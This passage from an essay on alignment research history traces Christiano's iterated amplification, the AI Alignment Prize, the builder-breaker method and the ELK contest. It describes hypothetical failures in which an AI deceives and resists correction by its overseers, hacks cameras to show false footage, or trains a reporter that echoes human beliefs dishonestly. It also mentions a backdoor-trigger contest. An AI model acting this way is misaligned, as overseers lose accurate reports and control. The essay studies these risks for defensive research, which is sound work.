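In his discussion with Wei Dai, Christiano named four kinds of progress he hoped to see before very powerful AI arrived. One was a clearer understanding of corrigibility, which is still unsettled; Max Harms proposed new definitions in 2024 in *CAST: Corrigibility as Singular Target*. Another was significant progress towards a core for meta-execution that researchers could test, though Christiano later judged meta-execution insufficient on its own.

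He wanted experiments that would show clearly how complex tasks break into simpler ones, and where incorrigible optimisation might enter. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei used iterated amplification to train models on five algorithmic problems, such as finding the shortest path through a graph. The models learned to solve them without an outside source of correct answers. This showed that the training loop can work, but a program, rather than a person, broke the problems down, and solving them required no understanding of what a user wants.

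The research organisation Ought tested something closer to Wei Dai's concern in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). Each participant saw a single step of an argument about a film review, without the review or the other steps. Participants identified some invalid arguments, but they often disagreed about individual steps, and Ought judged the method brittle even for arguments of one to five steps. This is modest evidence that people judge less reliably without context, although the task did not involve helping a user. A commenter under Wei Dai's post had suggested a more direct test, in which a team working in small pieces has to detect deceptive actions recommended by a malicious expert, but was told that nobody planned to run it.

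Christiano still hoped that researchers would apply amplification to a core problem of alignment, either by building competitive models of the world that people can interpret or by making AI more reliable. Part of the idea survives in Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which relies on "amplified oversight", in which AI systems help people judge work they could not judge alone. In debate, for example, AI systems point out flaws in each other's answers. This approach does not depend on hiding most of the input from overseers, so they can use unspoken knowledge but are also exposed to persuasion.

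Language models now learn about ambiguity and human wishes from whole documents before any overseer trains them to be helpful. Developers have in effect chosen large pieces, taken from more text than anyone could check. With such models, taking instructions too literally is less of a worry than whether the dispositions they acquire in later training hold up in new situations.

Recent evidence on this is mixed. Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained older versions of Anthropic's Claude to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models then almost never misbehaved when a test placed them in fictional dilemmas of their own. Training on cases similar to the test also improved test scores, but not the results of separate audits. This fits Rade's distinction, since practice in the required behaviour carried over less well than practice in reasoning about what is right.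 But Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Neither publication tests whether a model can learn to be helpful from an overseer who sees only small pieces.

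## The AI Alignment Prize and Christiano's later contests

While critics were examining iterated amplification, Christiano was also funding a much broader contest, the AI Alignment Prize. Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev, who both wrote for LessWrong, had announced it on 3 November 2017. It rewarded technical, philosophical and strategic ideas for AI alignment from professionals and amateurs.

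### Four rounds and a decline

The organisers had planned to pay $5,000 in the first round but tripled the sum. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018) reported in *Announcement* that the entries exceeded their hopes in both number and quality. Scott Garrabrant of MIRI won $5,000 for *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which classifies the ways that optimising a proxy for a goal can go wrong. Five others received $2,000 each.

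| Round | Period | Entries | Awards | Planned minimum | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | November to December 2017 | over 40 | 6 | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| 2 | January to April 2018 | 37 | 5 | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| 3 | April to June 2018 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 4 | July to December 2018 | 10 | 4 | $10,000 | $20,000 |

In the second round, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) gave the top award of $5,000 to Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter for a paper on sources of misalignment in reinforcement learning. Stuart Armstrong won $3,000 and Alex Zhu won $1,000; both took part in the debate over iterated amplification. In the third round, Vanessa Kosoy of MIRI won $7,500 for an essay on her research agenda, and Alexander Turner won $2,500 for two posts on preventing harmful side effects. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) suspected that two and a half months had been too short, so they kept the fourth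 round open until the end of the year, but even fewer people entered.

Mowshowitz and Slepnev then ended the prize in *Announcement* because participation had fallen from round to round. Slepnev, who had suggested stopping, attributed the early turnout to novelty and had no good ideas for restoring growth. He did not enjoy working on a project that was not growing, even for an important cause, and he thought that ten times the money would mostly attract bad entries.

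Entries kept falling even as the planned minimum went from about $270 per entry in the second round to $1,000 in the fourth, so something other than the odds was keeping people away. This counts against a commenter's objection that the number of entries should settle by itself because each entrant has a better chance when fewer people compete.

One entrant suggested that about 30 people had tried early on and then given up because the winning work looked more polished than anything they could produce. He had felt this himself in the second round, and others in the thread agreed. Another commenter thought people disliked competing with professional researchers who already had funding. Someone who worked on LessWrong believed that every winner either worked on alignment full time or had the financial support to do so. Turner corrected this, explaining that he had been taking courses and researching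 molecule design at the time, and had developed his winning idea in five to ten hours a week of spare time.

The commenters disagreed about the remedy. One concluded that beginners need gradual rewards, such as a subsidy for studying and mentoring, more than a single high-stakes competition. Others replied that good mentors were already the scarcest resource in the field. Another thought a year was too short a trial, because people will start six months of work only if they trust the prize will still exist when they finish. Mowshowitz promised to write up the lessons and asked readers to remind him. Several did, but one who later looked for the write-up could not find it.

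### How the two prizes differed

Christiano wrote in *Prize for probable problems* that his contest was "orthogonal and unrelated" to the AI Alignment Prize, but he invited people to submit work to both. He offered money for evidence against his own plan, iterated amplification, and chose the winners himself, whereas the larger AI Alignment Prize rewarded any kind of progress on alignment.

The contests also treated losing entries differently. Christiano asked critics to post their entries as public comments. The AI Alignment Prize also accepted entries by email, and in the first round its organizers declined to promise a full list of entries, since much of the prize's value lay in drawing attention to the winners alone. A contest for criticism has more reason to make every entry public, because a losing objection may still be correct.

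Wei Dai won money from both contests. He received $2,500 in the fourth round of the AI Alignment Prize for two posts on AI safety. Saunders, another of Christiano's winners, thought the contests had a similar structure. He was disappointed when the larger one ended because he had hoped it would give him an extra reason to finish his writing during his PhD.

Slepnev was judging the other prize, so he did not compete for Christiano's, but he still posted an objection. Christiano hoped that each round of amplification and distillation would preserve alignment. Slepnev argued that alignment depends heavily on what a system does in extreme situations, and that strong AI is an extreme situation. Behaviour in such situations is hard to test, so he saw no reason to expect even the first round to preserve alignment. For example, if a dangerous situation comes up once in a million questions, a test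 of 10,000 typical questions has only about a 1% chance of including it. Two models could therefore pass the same tests but behave very differently in the dangerous situation.

The reply, which appears to be Christiano's, granted that a model would fall back on habits suited to ordinary situations, but said the important question was whether it stayed corrigible in extreme ones. This required corrigibility to be a coherent idea that a model could learn easily, which the writer thought probable but far from certain. It also required training techniques that prevent catastrophic failures in unfamiliar situations, and the writer was less confident about those.

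Another commenter proposed an experiment with AlphaZero. AlphaZero's equivalent of the overseer is a fixed calculation of who has won. It takes in the whole board and is always correct, and the model cannot influence it. Researchers could remove some of these advantages and see whether training still stabilized. This would test what happens when a model can influence its overseer, but not how the model behaves in situations too extreme to recreate in an experiment.

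### The builder-breaker method

By 2021 Christiano had made the search for flaws a routine part of his own research. In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) describes alternating between thinking of a plausible alignment algorithm and thinking of a plausible story about how it fails. He rejects an algorithm if he can tell any plausible story, even an unlikely one, in which it produces an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction, or in which it cannot compete with unaligned AI. He chose this high standard partly to work faster, since imagining one failure is often easier than predicting how an algorithm will behave in practice. He put the chance of finding an algorithm with no plausible failure story at 25–50%.

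Iterated amplification is one of the algorithms he rejects in this way. In his failure story, an AI watches a vast number of videos and learns a model of the physical world that predicts events off camera, such as what code a computer is running. The search for this model is too large to divide among assistants, and it produces too many intermediate results for the trained AI to memorise. The overseer therefore cannot reconstruct the model's reasoning or get answers from it about off-screen events. Developers who refuse to use the model fall behind competitors, but an AI that uses it may choose a plan in which off-screen computers hack the cameras and show people pleasant but false footage.

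Christiano responded with a new proposal called imitative generalisation, which searches for models that predict the data well and that people can understand with help from AI assistants. He then looked for a way this could fail too. In his first failure story, the AI simulated the world in atomic detail. He found this inconsistent, because a computer cannot run such a simulation of a world that contains the computer itself, so he replaced the atoms with a simpler but still alien set of concepts. The proposal still failed in the revised story.

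In the comments, Christiano said he doubted there had ever been a time when he could not tell a story about how iterated amplification might fail. By early 2018, around the time he offered the prize, he thought it needed "more fundamental extra ingredients". Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, remarked that the story about off-screen events was mostly a clearer and more general form of early objections about translation and flashes of insight, both of which came up in the 2018 contest. Critics had therefore identified a problem that later helped change Christiano's approach, but he did not yet have a precise account of why it could be fatal.

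Wei Dai asked why the history of cryptography did not make Christiano more pessimistic, since systems with security proofs have still turned out to have flaws. Christiano replied that theorists can usually describe such attacks in advance, and that the people who build the systems often don't make security a priority. For AI, he expected at best convincing arguments and several years in which people tried and failed to find a plausible failure story, not a proof of safety.

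The names "builder" and "breaker" seem to date from December 2021, when Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) used them in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They wrote this report for the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano had founded after leaving OpenAI. Its example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and chooses its actions by predicting what a camera will show. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake may look perfect on camera, but the AI's predictions depend on knowing about the swap. A "reporter" is a part added to the model to answer questions about what the model knows. The problem, known as ELK, is how to train the reporter to answer honestly.

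One round of the game runs as follows:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy, such as training the reporter on questions easy enough for people to answer with confidence.
2. The breaker describes a case in which the strategy might fail. In the report's first case, the AI and the people represent the world with different networks of linked probabilities.
3. The builder describes the reporter that training should produce, which translates the AI's knowledge into human terms.
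4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training might produce instead, which works out what a person watching the video would believe and says that.

Both reporters give the same answers to the easy questions, so training doesn't clearly favour the honest one. If people make mistakes in their answers, training favours the reporter that imitates them. For example, if they get ten of 1,000 training questions wrong, the honest reporter matches 990 of their answers and the imitator matches all 1,000.

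Christiano's 2018 offer already contained much of this method, since he asked critics to play both sides, but he also asked them to show much more. They had to rule out every fix, whereas a breaker wins a round with one counterexample to one definite strategy. *My research methodology* treats an argument that rules out every fix as a possible end point, reached by combining many failure stories into an explanation of why alignment might be impossible. Christiano had in effect asked outsiders for the result of many rounds without giving them the chance to play those rounds.

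In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Abram Demski calls the builder/breaker game to some extent "just the ordinary philosophical method", but credits the ELK report with making it explicit. He prefers to see the game as cooperative, because researchers on both sides want the same thing. The exchange between Wei Dai and Christiano also fits this view, since it did more to clarify what corrigibility meant than to establish a winner.

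### The ELK contest

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center reversed the roles of the 2018 prize by holding a contest in which outsiders proposed solutions to ELK and the Center looked for counterexamples. In the first round it evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000. The Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* gives the number of recipients as eight, but it names only seven people, listing Jacob Hilton twice. Sam Marks received the largest award, $20,000. Holden Karnofsky would have received $15,000 but was ineligible because he sat on the Center's board.

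The Center planned to publish summaries of the proposals with their counterexamples, so a proposal could evidently win money without solving the problem. According to LessWrong, the contest attracted 197 entries and paid $274,000 to 32 winners. That is more than four times the $60,000 that the AI Alignment Prize paid over four rounds, and 27 times what Christiano paid his critics.

The larger sums probably helped, and so did the task, since an entrant could read several worked rounds and try to add one more move. In 2018, by contrast, critics first had to piece together Christiano's plan from scattered blog posts. ELK remained unsolved. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the Center's later work on estimating a neural network's average output from its weights, more efficiently than by running it on random inputs.

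### Prizes as a way to buy criticism

OscarD (2026) argues in *AI safety prizes* that a prize is most useful when nobody can predict who will succeed and anyone can check the result. It is hard to predict who will produce useful criticism of an alignment plan. Christiano's largest award, for instance, went to someone who had not entered. But not everyone can check such criticism easily, because people can disagree for years about whether an objection is decisive.

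OscarD warns that when experts judge by opinion, entrants may learn to please them instead of doing the best work. He doubts that anyone can specify a solution to alignment precisely enough to avoid this. In a brief 2022 investigation of a much larger alignment prize, the research organisation Rethink Priorities reported a similar concern from Mark Xu, one of the ELK report's three authors. Xu's concern was that entrants need to know what a winning proposal would require, and that it is not enough for a few researchers to think it will work. The ELK contest partly addressed this because other people can examine a counterexample, but the Center still decided which ones counted.

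Subjective judging was less of a problem for Christiano's purpose in 2018, because he was the best judge of which arguments affected him, and he said afterwards that the contest had helped clarify his thinking. Outsiders can conclude much less from the awards, because a plan's author may undervalue the most damaging objections to it.

It is also unclear how much work the money prompted. Garrabrant said that *Goodhart Taxonomy* had sat in his drafts for months, about 20% written, and would probably have stayed unfinished without the AI Alignment Prize. Kosoy said that she would probably not have written her winning essay, or would have written it much later. Another commenter had considered writing more for the prize but did no extra work. These are a few people's recollections, and the two favourable ones come from winners.

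When a reader complained that the second round had rewarded a 67-page paper that was already under way, the funder, evidently Christiano, defended the award. He argued that refusing to pay for such work would leave the money with him instead of a researcher, and would push future winners to pretend that the prize had motivated them. He wanted people to be paid reliably for good alignment work, whatever had prompted it. This policy is a reasonable way to support a field, but it makes it harder to tell whether a prize produces criticism that would not otherwise exist.

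More money may not solve this. Commenting on *AI safety prizes*, Austin wrote that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy's very well-paid contests for criticism and new causes had produced disappointing results. He thought organisers underestimate the work of seeking out entrants and giving them quick feedback.

Contests to break something work better when the organisers can check the answers. OscarD cites a $50,000 competition by the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in which entrants looked for the trigger for a backdoor that the organisers had put in a model. The organisers knew the trigger, so they could recognise a correct answer immediately. A similar contest could test a working version of meta-execution by paying anyone who got a malicious instruction past it, but in 2018 no such version existed.
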